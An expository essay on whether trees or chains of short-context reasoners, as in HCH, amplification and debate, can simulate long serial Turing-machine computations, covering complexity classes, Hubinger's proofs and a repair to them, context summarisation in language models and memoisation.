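# Whether trees of short-context reasoners can simulate long serial computation

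## The question and the terms it needs

Several proposals for supervising AI systems build the answer to a hard question out of many small pieces of work. A reasoner, which may be a person or a trained model, reads a short question, thinks briefly, passes sub-questions to copies of itself if it needs to, and returns a short answer. Each such episode is a call. The copies can ask sub-questions too, so the calls form a tree. The hope is that the whole tree can answer questions that would overwhelm any one reasoner. Some work splits up easily; for example, a thousand people can search a thousand books. A long serial computation looks like the hardest case, because every step needs the result of the one before, and it isn't obvious what a crowd of reasoners with short memories could contribute.

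### A million steps, fifteen minutes at a time

A row of a hundred squares, each black or white, is joined at the ends to form a ring. A fixed rule produces the next row, with the colour of each new square depending on the square above it and that square's two neighbours. The task is to apply the rule a million times and report the colour of the fiftieth square. Suppose there is no shortcut, so finding the last row requires working out every earlier one. Each worker has one page of paper and fifteen minutes, about enough to write out one new row and check it, and then leaves for good.

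Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined almost the same arrangement. His "computer" (the word then meant a person who calculates) does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets about the work. Before leaving, he writes a note of instructions that must enable someone to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape together completely determine the state of the calculation, so nobody has to remember anything. However, Turing's worker comes back to a tape of any length, while the workers here hand over a single page, which has room for a row of a hundred squares but not a billion.

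With a hundred squares, the obvious plan is for each worker to copy out the next row, add one to a counter, and pass the page on. Whether the workers can then simulate the computation depends on which of several meanings of "can simulate" we use.

The plan succeeds if the only requirement is to get the right answer eventually. It also does well on total work, since a million steps should take roughly a million sittings. It does badly on waiting time. A million fifteen-minute sittings in sequence take 250,000 hours, or about 28 and a half years of nonstop work, and hiring more people doesn't help because each worker has to wait for the previous page. The plan also needs very reliable workers. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a slip that spoils everything after it, the final answer has about a 37% chance of being right. If the chance of a slip is one in a hundred thousand, that falls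 to about 1 in 22,000.

In a different plan, workers pass on the colours of single squares instead of whole rows. To find the colour of one square, a worker asks three colleagues for the colours of the three squares above it, and each colleague does the same. Each page carries very little, even if the row has a billion squares. But the number of questions triples with each row, reaching 3²⁰, or nearly 3.5 billion, after only twenty rows. The plan gives the right answer in principle but takes too much work to be practical. So the bare claim that a tree of short-context reasoners can (or can't) simulate serial computation is hard to assess until someone says whether the tree only has to be correct in principle or also has to limit the size of each page and the total number of questions.

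### HCH, amplification and debate

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealised tree that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described in 2016. A person named Hugh has a question-answering machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If Hugh is asked about a mathematical conjecture, he might notice that three lemmas would settle it and ask the machine about each one separately. The copy working on the first lemma might split it again. The recursion has to end. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, the chain of copies goes on for ever, and the definition doesn't determine an answer, because any answer would satisfy it. Hugh avoids this by asking only questions that are smaller than his own in some fixed sense, such as having fewer rows left to compute.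 Nobody could build HCH literally, because its size is unlimited. Messages in weak HCH are plain text of moderate length, while those in strong HCH may also contain pointers to text of any length.

Amplification turns the idea into a training method. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert H answers a question with the help of a model X. H poses a sub-question, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H answers the original question. Training then teaches X to predict the answers that H and X produce together. At the start X answers at random, so it can learn only how H answers questions that need no help. Once X can answer those, H can use them as sub-questions of slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what Christiano and colleagues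 call an "exponentially large team" of copies of H. Each round of training runs only one level of the tree, never the whole team, and the finished model need not follow the decomposition. One of the paper's five toy tasks is a small serial computation. Given a shuffle of 64 items, the model has to say where an item ends up after as many as 64 repetitions (a hand-written program took the place of the human).

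*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a human who answers a question with access to a model M, and calls repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) imitative amplification. If M imitated Amp(M) perfectly, it would answer every question as the human does with M's help. The same condition defines HCH, so results about the ideal tree bear on the training method.

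In debate, agents compete instead of cooperating. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The points and counterpoints that bear on the question may form an enormous tree, but a single debate follows only one path through it, so it can stay short. Irving and colleagues think this holds even for arguments that seem irreducibly long because their steps run in sequence. One debater states the result at the halfway point, the other picks the half to dispute, and they repeat this on the chosen half. For the million rows, about twenty halvings lead to a single application of the rule, which a judge with fifteen minutes can check.

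### Turing machines and configurations

The literature makes exact claims about what these arrangements compute by comparing them with a Turing machine, a mathematical model that is simple enough to reason about but can run any algorithm. The machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head over one cell, and a state from a finite list. For every combination of state and symbol under the head, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the next state, and which way the head moves, if at all. Turing modelled the machine on a person calculating on paper, and justified his definitions by the limits of human memory.

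Here is a machine that adds one to a binary number. It starts over the rightmost digit in the state "carry". If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves one cell left and stays in "carry". If it reads a 0, it writes 1, switches to the state "done" and halts. On the number 101 (five) it runs as follows:

| Moment | State | Head over | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | carry | cell 3 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 | carry | cell 2 | 1 0 0 |
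| 2 | done | cell 2 | 1 1 0 |

The tape ends at 110, which is six. Each line of the table is a configuration, a full snapshot of the state, the head position and the tape contents. (Turing's 1936 paper calls this a "complete configuration" and uses "configuration" for the state and the scanned symbol alone.) Every line follows from only the rules and the line above it, so a configuration is the natural thing to write on the page that one worker hands to the next. Consecutive lines also differ very little, because a step changes at most one cell of the tape, the one under the head.

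Time is the number of steps the machine takes before it halts, two in this run. Space is the number of tape cells it uses, including those that hold the input, so three here. Time can be far larger than space. With two states, three head positions and 2³ = 8 possible tapes, this machine has 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 configurations on three cells. A machine that returned to an earlier configuration would repeat itself for ever, so one that halts must do so within 48 configurations. On a hundred cells the same count gives 2 × 100 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10³². A machine that counts upwards in binary until its hundred cells are full takes more than 10³⁰ steps, though its configuration at any step would fit on a page. A limit on how much each worker can read therefore does not by itself put a modest limit on the length of the computation the workers can carry out together.

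### Six complexity classes

A complexity class groups problems by the resources a machine needs to solve them. The problems here are yes-or-no questions with many instances, such as "is this number prime?", and n is the length of an instance in symbols. A quantity is polynomial in n if it is bounded by a fixed power of n, up to a constant factor. It is exponential if the bound has the form 2 raised to a polynomial in n. At n = 100, the polynomial n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The classes describe how resource needs grow with n, so a single calculation of fixed size, like the million rows of a hundred squares, is neither polynomial nor exponential until we specify how the number of rows grows with the width.

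| Class | A problem belongs to it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | some machine answers it in polynomial time | Does this road map connect town A to town B? |
| NP | some machine can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time | Do some of the numbers on this list add up exactly to the target? |
| PSPACE | some machine answers it in polynomial space, however long that takes | Can the first player force a win from this Go position, if the game has a polynomial limit on turns? |
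| EXP | some machine answers it in exponential time | Does this program say "yes" within T steps, where the question gives T in ordinary digits? |
| NEXP | some machine can check a proposed proof of "yes" in exponential time | A one-page rule says which of 2¹⁰⁰ towns are neighbours. Do three colours suffice to colour them all so that no neighbours match? |
| R | some machine always halts with the right answer, with no limit on time or space | Is this statement about whole numbers, which mentions addition but not multiplication, true? |

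The proof that some of the numbers 3, 9, 14, 20 and 31 add up to 37 is 3 + 14 + 20, which anyone can check quickly even if finding it took a while. Irving and colleagues use this contrast between P and NP to separate tasks that people can do themselves from tasks where they can only recognise a good answer. In NEXP the proof may be exponentially long. A colouring of 2¹⁰⁰ towns could never be written out in full, and it is hard to tell from the page with the rule whether such a colouring exists.

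The row-of-squares problem is in PSPACE if the instance gives the number of rows in ordinary digits. The number of rows can then be exponential in the number of digits, but the machine only has to store the current row and a counter. Irving and colleagues give a general version as one of their examples of a PSPACE problem, in which a process is simulated over exponentially many steps while its state stays polynomial in size.

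R is the class of decidable problems, and some well-defined problems lie outside it. Turing proved that no machine can take the description of an arbitrary machine and always determine whether the described machine will ever print a 0.

Each class in the table contains the one above it. A machine can settle an NP problem in polynomial space by trying every possible proof in turn and wiping the tape between attempts. PSPACE lies inside EXP by the counting argument above, since a machine with polynomial space has only exponentially many configurations to pass through before it must halt or repeat. Complexity theorists have proved that P is strictly smaller than EXP, NP than NEXP, and NEXP than R. For each pair of neighbours from P up to NEXP (P and NP, NP and PSPACE, PSPACE and EXP, EXP and NEXP), they believe that the larger class is strictly larger but have no proof. At least one of the first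 three pairs must differ, since P and EXP differ, but nobody has shown which. The literature on debate sometimes states such beliefs as fact. For example, Irving and colleagues write that #P, a class of counting problems, sits strictly inside PSPACE, which is commonly believed but unproved. A proof would also separate P from PSPACE.

### What a tree of calls uses up

Time and space on a Turing machine don't translate directly into the resources that many reasoners use, so trees need their own measures. The context is everything that one reasoner can see during its call, including the question, its own notes and any answers it gets back. Its maximum length is s, which is one page in the example. The number of calls per reasoner is how many sub-questions one reasoner may ask, and s limits this number because a reasoner comparing twenty answers side by side needs room for all twenty. Depth is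 the largest number of calls nested inside one another. Total work is the number of calls in the tree times the work done in each. The critical path is the longest run of steps that must happen one after another, however many reasoners work in parallel.

A chain is a tree in which each reasoner makes at most one further call. Comparing the million-call chain with a tree of about the same size shows how much the measures can differ. In the tree below, every reasoner above the bottom level asks ten sub-questions, and each call contains fifteen minutes of work.

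| Arrangement | Depth | Total work | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 calls | 1,000,000 calls, about 28.5 years |
| Tree, each reasoner sends its ten questions together | 7 | 1,111,111 calls | 7 calls, 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Tree, each reasoner waits for one answer before asking the next question | 7 | 1,111,111 calls | 1,111,111 calls, about 31.7 years |

The middle line shows why trees are attractive, and the last line shows that branching alone doesn't save time. A shallow tree saves time only if the reasoners can ask their questions without waiting for each other's answers. This looks impossible in a serial computation, because the reasoner responsible for row 500,001 can't start until someone has produced row 500,000.

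### Accessing a complexity class

In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger (2020) ranks proposals for training AI systems by the complexity class that each one "accesses". Each proposal involves a human and a model trained to minimise some loss function. The proposal accesses a class C if, for every problem in C, the human has a strategy under which every model with optimal loss answers all instances of the problem correctly. The human may choose a different strategy for each problem but must use the same one for all instances of that problem. A strategy fails if any model with optimal loss gives a wrong answer, even if others are always correct.

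Three assumptions go with the definition.

- H works in polynomial time, and can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it.
- The training procedure and the model have no computational limits, so M actually reaches the optimum, however much computing that would take.
- H has oracle access to M during training.

An oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step. When M is an oracle, H's running time includes writing a question and reading the reply, but not whatever M does in between. A polynomial-time H can therefore ask only polynomially many questions, each of polynomial length, but any one reply may be the result of an exponentially large tree of further calls. Complexity theorists also model human judgement as an oracle when they want a result that doesn't depend on how the human arrives at an answer.

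The definition requires only that M's answer is right whenever M is optimal, so H need not be able to verify it. The simplest case is imitation, where H answers alone and M copies the result. An optimal M then solves what H solves, and the proposal accesses P. Every higher entry in Hubinger's list depends on giving H help. Debate accesses PSPACE, and imitative amplification accesses EXP with weak HCH and R with strong HCH. Debate with cross-examination, in which the judge can question copies of a debater that cannot see one another's answers, accesses NEXP. These are all lower bounds, because each entry is based on a strategy that somebody has found, and a better strategy could still move a proposal into a higher class.

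## Passing the whole state down a chain of calls

The simplest way for short calls to run a Turing machine is to put the whole configuration into every message. A call receives a configuration, works out one transition, and asks another call what verdict the machine reaches from the new configuration. It then returns the answer unchanged. The workers with the ring of squares did nearly the same thing, except that they left after handing over the page, while a caller in HCH waits for an answer.

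### Five calls to add one to seven

With a small change, the machine that adds one to a binary number can decide whether the sum fits in the number's existing digits. In the state "carry", the machine turns a 1 into a 0 and moves left, as before. If it reads a 0, it writes 1 and accepts. If it moves past the left end of the number and reads a blank, it rejects. The table shows the calls for 0111 (seven). Each message gives the state, the tape to the left of the head, the symbol under the head, and the tape to the right.

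| Call | Message received | Work done | Message sent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does 0111 plus one fit in four digits? | Sets up the starting configuration | carry; left 011; head 1; right empty |
| 2 | carry; left 011; head 1; right empty | Writes 0, moves left | carry; left 01; head 1; right 0 |
| 3 | carry; left 01; head 1; right 0 | Writes 0, moves left | carry; left 0; head 1; right 00 |
| 4 | carry; left 0; head 1; right 00 | Writes 0, moves left | carry; left empty; head 0; right 000 |
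| 5 | carry; left empty; head 0; right 000 | Writes 1, accepts | None; the call answers "yes" |

Call 5 returns "yes" to call 4, which returns it to call 3, and so on up to call 1. The chain for 1111 would have six calls, and the last would read a blank and return "no". Each call contains at most two configurations, the one it received and the one it sent on.

### Hubinger's two rules

Hubinger's first result about amplification used exactly this chain to show that imitative amplification with weak HCH accesses PSPACE. (*Weak HCH accesses EXP* came later and uses a strategy that branches.) Take any problem in PSPACE, and a machine that decides it in polynomial space. Given a question p, the human H follows two rules:

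1. If p arrives alone, ask the model M about p together with the machine's starting configuration, and return M's answer.
2. If p arrives with a configuration, work out one step of the machine. If the new state is "accept" or "reject", return that. Otherwise ask M about p together with the new configuration, and return M's answer.

Both rules take polynomial time. Under the first, H copies out the n symbols of p and later copies back a one-word verdict. Under the second, looking up the transition takes constant time because the machine's table has a fixed size. Copying the tape to the left and right of the head takes longer, but the machine uses polynomial space, so the tape is only polynomially long. H has oracle access to M, so the time M takes doesn't count toward H's running time.

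Hubinger's loss is the average of −log(the probability M gives to H's answer) over a distribution that gives every question some chance of appearing. The loss is zero only if M gives H's answer to every question with certainty, so an optimal M satisfies M(q) = H(q, M) for all q. This includes questions about configurations in the middle of a run, which no outside user would ask.

The proof finishes by induction on i, the number of steps the machine has left from a given configuration. If i = 1, H computes the step, which gives the verdict, and returns it, so M returns it too. Now suppose M returns the correct verdict for every configuration with i − 1 steps left. From a configuration with i steps left, H computes one step and reaches a configuration with i − 1 left. M returns the correct verdict for that configuration, and H copies it. In the table, call 5 is the case i = 1 and call 2 is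 the case i = 4. The machine halts on every input, so its starting configuration has a finite number of steps left, and M therefore returns the correct verdict for p.

Read literally, Hubinger's construction needs a small repair. The starting configuration has an empty tape, with p passed alongside it, and neither rule writes the input onto the tape, so the machine has nothing to read. H can fix this by writing the input there under the first rule, as call 1 does above. The requirement that the machine halts matters more. If the machine looped from some configuration, the rules would not determine M's answer there, just as they don't when Hugh forwards every question unchanged. M may well give nonsense answers about such configurations, but a run that starts properly never reaches one.

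The induction doesn't limit i, which can be exponential in n. But training would have to work backwards from the end of the run, one step at a time, so a run of a million steps needs something like a million rounds of training unless M generalises from short runs to long ones.

The same two rules work for approval-based amplification, in which the human H scores M's answers and M learns to get high scores. H works out the answer the rules would give and scores M's answer by how close it is to that one.

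### Why a chain gets no further than PSPACE

Suppose each call makes at most one further call and messages have polynomial length. An ordinary machine can then simulate the chain in polynomial space. It keeps the current message on its tape, does the reasoner's polynomial-time work, writes the next message and erases everything else. The last call's answer is also the answer to the original question, because the earlier calls return it unchanged. So such a chain can't decide anything outside PSPACE.

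Callers can't get past this limit by doing more with the answer than repeating it, for example by combining it with notes they made before they started waiting. The simulating machine can't store the notes of exponentially many callers, but it can recreate any one caller's notes by running the chain again from the top and counting down to that caller. It starts with the last caller and works back to the first. For a chain of N calls this takes roughly N²/2 calls' worth of work, which is very slow, but the space stays polynomial. A chain that ends never makes the same call twice, so N is at most exponential, and a counter that goes up to N needs only polynomially many digits.

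The limit therefore depends on each call asking only one question. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* keeps the messages at polynomial length but lets each call ask several questions, which is enough to reach EXP.

### Waiting callers and a coordinator

In a nested chain, every caller waits until the last call finishes. With a million rows of squares, nearly a million workers would have finished their pages and be waiting only to pass on an answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) distinguishes local space, the length of the longest single context, from global space, the combined length of all open contexts, including those of waiting callers. At a hundred squares a page, the nested chain has a local space of a few hundred symbols and a global space of about a hundred million.

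A coordinator can avoid the queue of waiting callers by giving the starting configuration to one worker, then passing each returned configuration to another worker. Only two calls are ever open, the coordinator's and the current worker's. However, the old configurations collect in the coordinator's context. In the basic system of Yang and colleagues, software adds each returned answer to the end of the caller's text and never removes it. If the coordinator's context has room for ten returned configurations, it is full after ten calls.

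So the coordinator has to discard old results. One way is tail recursion, a programming technique in which a worker returns the next call as its result. The software removes the call from the coordinator's text when it launches the next worker, so the text doesn't grow. Yang and colleagues prove that, with tail recursion, a fixed number of levels is enough to simulate any machine that uses S cells and T steps, provided S is at least the length of the input. The contexts have length proportional to S, and the total amount of text is proportional to T.

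An ordinary program can also act as the coordinator. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used one to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without a larger disk resting on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The program put these into the next prompt and saved the move in a list that no model read. The system made all the moves correctly, though it needed a vote among several calls to choose each one. So a chain of a million hand-overs is possible in practice, at least when somebody supplies the strategy and the state is as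 small as the position of 20 disks.

### Summarising and carrying on

A language model that reasons at length on its own has the coordinator's problem too, because its working accumulates in one context. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained models to mark working for deletion. The model writes special markers where a stretch of working begins, where its result begins, and where the result ends. When the last marker appears, a fixed rule deletes the working and keeps the result and everything before the stretch. If the result itself opens a new stretch, it replaces the old one, and the model continues from its own summary. This amounts to a chain of calls in which the summary is the message and the work between two summaries is the call.

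For a Turing machine it is clear what the summary should contain. In the construction that Yang and colleagues use, each step of the machine adds one token to the text, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. After three steps on 0111, the text is the input followed by "carry, 0, left" three times. A function they call the state function turns this record into the current configuration: state "carry", tape 0000, head over the first cell. In general, a state function has to meet three conditions:

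- The next token after the summary is the same as the next token after the full text.
- If two texts have the same summary, they still have the same summary after the same continuation.
- Summarising a summary changes nothing.

The timing of the summaries also matters. Suppose the configuration takes up 1,000 tokens and the machine runs for a million steps. If the model summarises after every step, the context stays short, but the model writes a billion tokens of summaries. Yang and colleagues instead have it wait until the text is twice as long as its summary would be. The model starts from a summary of 1,000 tokens, adds 1,000 steps, and writes a new summary of 1,000 tokens. Repeating this a thousand times takes two million tokens in total, and the context never goes far above 3,000.

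They prove that for every Turing machine, a fixed-size transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) can simulate it this way, with context length proportional to the machine's space and total tokens proportional to its steps. With contexts of polynomial length, the method solves every problem in PSPACE, while a model that keeps all its working solves only problems in P. A chain of calls has the same limit, and the 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues proves that no other way of managing a single context can exceed it.

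| Arrangement | Calls open at once | What happens to old configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Nested chain | All of them, by the end | Each stays with a waiting caller |
| Coordinator and workers | Two | The coordinator has to discard them |
| Summarise and continue | One | The deletion rule removes them |

The theorem guarantees that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training would find it. The experiments are somewhat encouraging. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, with 25 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens, on worked solutions to Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver deduces from clues who lives in which of five houses and who owns the fish. It answered 97% of new puzzles correctly. Without the deletion rule, the same network answered 25% correctly. A full solution could run to 151,192 tokens, and deletion reduced the longest context to 3,335. But only about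 78% of the model's reasoning steps matched those of the correct algorithm, so it often got the right answer without following the computation exactly. That may be good enough for a puzzle, but the emulation proof requires every hand-over to be exact.

### What a chain costs

Let T be the number of steps in the computation, t the number of steps that one call performs, and s the largest number of symbols that fit in a call's context. The chain needs T/t calls, and each hand-over copies up to s symbols, so the chain copies up to (T/t) × s symbols. For a million steps and messages of 1,000 symbols, that is a billion symbols with one step per call, and a million with a thousand steps per call. PENCIL gets the same saving by waiting before it summarises. The saving is limited because a reasoner who writes out each step needs room for all t steps as well as the configuration.

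Waiting time is harder to reduce. A million calls of fifteen minutes take about 28.5 years, as before. At one second per call, they take about 11.6 days. In a nested chain, each caller also has to pass the verdict back, and if that takes a second per caller, the total doubles to about 23 days.

Longer calls reduce only the time spent on hand-overs. Suppose a worker spends five of the fifteen minutes reading and copying the page, and ten working out the new row. A worker who did ten rows before handing over would need 105 minutes, and the 100,000 calls would take about 20 years instead of 28.5. Even without hand-overs, a million rows at ten minutes each would take 19 years. In general, if a hand-over takes time a and a step takes time b, a chain of T steps with t steps per call takes (T/t) × a + T × b, and a larger t shrinks only the first term.

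Extra workers could help if they knew their starting configurations in advance. When Meyerson and colleagues estimated how often a model gets a step wrong, they already knew the correct solution, so they could sample steps from anywhere in it and send them off in batches. In a new computation, the later configurations aren't known yet, so workers can't start from them.

These requirements make most PSPACE problems impractical for an actual chain. At one step per second, the binary counter on a hundred cells would take over 3 × 10²² years.

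### What has to be in the message

A hand-over works if the message contains everything about the past that can still affect the answer. Leaving out even a small item can make the answer wrong. Suppose the messages for 1111 gave the state and the tape but not the position of the head. After two steps, the tape reads 1100 and the head is over the second digit. The correct run turns both remaining 1s into 0s, runs off the left end and rejects. A worker who assumed the head was over the last digit would read a 0 there and accept.

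The rest of the message depends on the task. The workers with the ring of squares need a counter, because the row alone doesn't show how many rows are still to come. The usual strategy for the Towers of Hanoi alternates between moving the smallest disk and moving another one, so the message must include the previous move as well as the position of the disks. It must also include the rules unless every worker already knows them. Meyerson and colleagues put the whole strategy into every prompt.

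In most work that people give to language models, nobody has a list of what matters. Agents that write software or search the web for hours fill up their contexts. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes how products such as Claude Code and Codex have the model summarise its context and continue when the limit gets close, which builders of agents call compaction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) formalises compaction as a rule that a compressor replaces the text whenever it is longer than the budget. The replacement is then the only record of the past that the agent or any later compaction can use. Whatever one summary leaves out is lost to the rest of the chain, unless the agent can look it up again.

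The PENCIL rule for when to summarise assumes the model can tell how long the necessary state is. Agents have to use cruder triggers. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent that waits until its context is nearly full works for a long time with stale and mistaken text in it, while one that summarises at fixed intervals often interrupts a subtask and loses information it still needs. The method in *CompactionRL* (2026) keeps the last few turns verbatim beside the summary and trains the model to write summaries that lead to success.

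*CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes long runs in which an agent succeeded, summarises the context partway through, and has a model finish the task from the summary. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 5, finished 68.5% of the tasks correctly, and the average was 56.7%. A model with the full text would sometimes fail too, so the summary doesn't cause every failure. Still, these results fall far short of the lossless hand-over that the emulation proofs assume.

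A better summariser can't help if the state is too long. A row of 1,000 black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible colourings, but a message of 900 black or white marks can take only 2⁹⁰⁰ forms, so on average 2¹⁰⁰ colourings must share each message. If two colourings that share a message should lead to different verdicts, the chain gets at least one of them wrong, no matter how able the workers are. The chain can still work if the rows that actually come up have short descriptions, such as "all white except square 7". But if a computation really uses more memory than a message can hold, no worker can pass on the whole state, and each call has to request only the part that the next step needs.

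## Asking for one memory cell at one moment

Even when the state is too long for any message, a reasoner can ask a question with a short answer, such as "What is in cell j after step i?" A Turing machine changes at most one cell per step, and its head moves at most one cell. So a reasoner who knows the contents of cells j−1, j and j+1 after step i−1 can work out that answer from the machine's table. It asks three copies of itself for those contents, and they ask other copies about step i−2, and so on back to the input. The workers who passed on the colours of single squares did the same for the ring.

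### Cells against time

Picture a grid with a column for each cell of the tape and a row for each moment, with the input in the top row. Each box contains the symbol in that cell at that moment, and the box under the head also contains the state. Here is the grid for the machine that decides whether 0111 plus one fits in four digits:

| After step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
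| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, head, "carry" |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, head, "carry" | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, head, "carry" | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, head, "carry" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, head, "accept" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To fill in a box, a reasoner needs only the box directly above it and that box's left and right neighbours. If the head was in the box directly above, the machine's table gives the new symbol. If the head was in one of the neighbours and moves into this column, the symbol stays the same and the box gains the new state. Otherwise the reasoner copies the box above.

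To find what is in cell 1 after step 4, the reasoner asks about cells 0, 1 and 2 after step 3 (cell 0 is the blank to the left of the number). It learns that the head was in cell 1, over a 0, in the state "carry". In that situation the machine writes 1 and accepts, so the answer is 1. The copy of the reasoner responsible for cell 1 after step 3 had to find out how the head got there. It learned that after step 2 the head was in cell 2, over a 1, so the machine wrote 0 and moved left. After step 1 the head was in cell 3, and at the start it was in cell 4, over the last digit of the input. The questions stop there because the input gives the starting contents of each cell.

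The first reasoner must also know which cell contains the verdict. Here it is cell 1, but in general the head could stop anywhere, and a very long tape has too many cells to check. One remedy is to make the machine return to a fixed cell before accepting or rejecting, and then stay there. The first reasoner can then ask about that cell at any moment late enough for the machine to have finished.

### A short question about a long computation

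Each question names a moment between 0 and T and one of S cells, which takes about log T + log S symbols. For example, a question about cell 1,000,000,000 at moment 1,000,000 needs only 17 digits to specify both, even though the memory has a billion cells. The answer is even shorter, because a cell has a fixed, finite number of possible contents, however long the computation runs.

A message of polynomial length can pick out one cell at one moment of an exponentially long computation because it identifies both by number. Suppose a machine runs for 2^(n²) steps on an input of n symbols. For n = 100 that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 3,011 decimal digits. The head reaches at most one new cell per step, so a cell's number is no longer than that. The two numbers together take a little over 6,000 digits, which is a few pages, while the tape may be too long for anyone to write out. More generally,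 if the number of steps T is 2 raised to a polynomial in n, then log T is polynomial in n. The message also has to include the n symbols of the input, since questions about moment 0 are questions about the input.

### Hubinger's rules and a repair

Hubinger's proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* uses this recursion but numbers the cells from the head. Cell 0 is always the one under the head, cell −1 is the one to its left, and cell 1 is the one to its right. Take any problem in EXP and a machine that decides it. The human H follows three rules, asking the model M for help:

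1. Given the problem p alone, H works out a number of steps by which the machine must have halted, asks M for the state at that moment, and returns the verdict. (A machine that has halted stays in its final state.)
2. Given a request for the state and the symbol under the head after step i, H asks M for the same two things after step i−1, and for the symbols on either side of the head at that moment. From these H can tell the new state and the symbol that the head finds wherever it goes.
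3. Given a request for the symbol j cells from the head after step i, H asks M for the state and the symbol under the head after step i−1, and looks up the head's movement h, which is −1, 0 or 1. The cell that is now j cells from the head was j + h cells from it before the move, so H asks M for the symbol at that distance after step i−1.

Because cells are numbered from the head, H never has to search for the verdict. H answers questions about step 0 directly. As with the chain, Hubinger's version starts from an empty tape, so to handle an input, H has to supply the input's symbols instead of blanks.

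The third rule also contains a slip. When j + h = 0, the requested cell is the one the head has just left, and the machine wrote on it during step i. Hubinger has H return the symbol that was under the head after step i−1, which is the symbol the machine read in step i rather than the one it wrote. In the example above, step 1 replaces the last 1 with a 0 and moves left. If asked for the symbol one cell to the right of the head after step 1, H would return 1, but the cell contains 0.

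This causes no error in the adding machine because it never returns to a cell. Another machine might change a 1 to a 0, move left, move right again, and accept if it finds a 0. It should accept, but under the rule as written it finds the old 1 and rejects.

The theorem holds with either of two repairs. The first is to have H return, whenever j + h = 0, the symbol that the machine writes. H already knows the state and the symbol read, so it only has to look up the written symbol in the machine's table. Yang and colleagues (2026) handle this case correctly in the recursion they use to prove a similar theorem about language models that call themselves. The second repair is to keep the rule and choose a machine that never writes and moves in the same step. Such a machine doesn't change a cell on the step when it moves away from it, and any machine can be rewritten this way with at most twice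 as many steps.

The rest of the proof is an induction on i. H answers questions about step 0 directly from the input, and an optimal M gives the same answers as H. If M is right about every question about step i−1, then H is right about step i, and so is M. This induction starts with the first step of the run, whereas the induction for the chain started with the last step and worked backwards. Training would follow the same order, so M would learn early moments before late ones. No question can lead back to itself, because questions about step i lead only to questions about step i−1.

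H's own work takes polynomial time. The time limit in the first rule is exponential in n, but H only has to write it in binary, where 2^(n²) is a 1 followed by n² zeros.

A commenter on Hubinger's earlier post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which introduced the two rules for the chain, sketched a cleaner proof. The commenter numbers the cells from a fixed point, so H doesn't have to track how each cell's distance from the head changes. H answers only yes-or-no questions about whether a given cell has a given value at a given time, or whether the head is at a given position at that time. Each answer is a simple function of a constant number of answers about earlier times, and H can answer directly at time 0. The sketch leaves out the machine's state, but it is easy to add, for example by asking whether the head was at position x in state q. Hubinger replied that the argument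 was right and that he was already preparing his own version.

So weak HCH can decide every problem in EXP, while a chain with messages of the same length can decide only those in PSPACE. Go illustrates the difference. Go on boards of any size is in PSPACE if the number of turns has a polynomial limit. Without that limit, as Yang and colleagues note, it is EXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in EXP. A tree can decide this version, but a chain can't unless PSPACE and EXP are equal.

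### Asking each question only once

The recursion is wasteful if every reasoner works out its answer from scratch, because the number of calls triples with each step back, as it did with the single squares of the ring. Twenty steps need about 3.5 billion calls (3²⁰) at the bottom level and about 5.2 billion in the whole tree.

Nearly all of these calls are repeats. Only 2k + 1 cells can affect the answer from k steps back, so the 3.5 billion calls at the bottom are for just 41 cells. The two outermost cells get one call each, and the middle cell gets about 377 million. The whole tree contains 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 41 = 21² = 441 distinct questions.

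Memoisation means storing each answer so that nobody has to work out a repeated question again. It reduces the 5.2 billion calls to 441:

| Arrangement for 20 steps | What an answer describes | Calls | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | The whole configuration, passed along in the messages | 20 | 20 |
| One cell at a time, nothing stored | One cell | 5,230,176,601 | 21 |
| One cell at a time, with memoisation | One cell | 441 | 21 |

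A run of T steps on S cells has at most (T + 1) × S distinct questions, or about 100 million for the million rows of a hundred squares. The chain of workers also writes about 100 million squares, but it writes a hundred on each page. So with memoisation, asking for single squares takes more calls than the chain but produces about the same number of squares.

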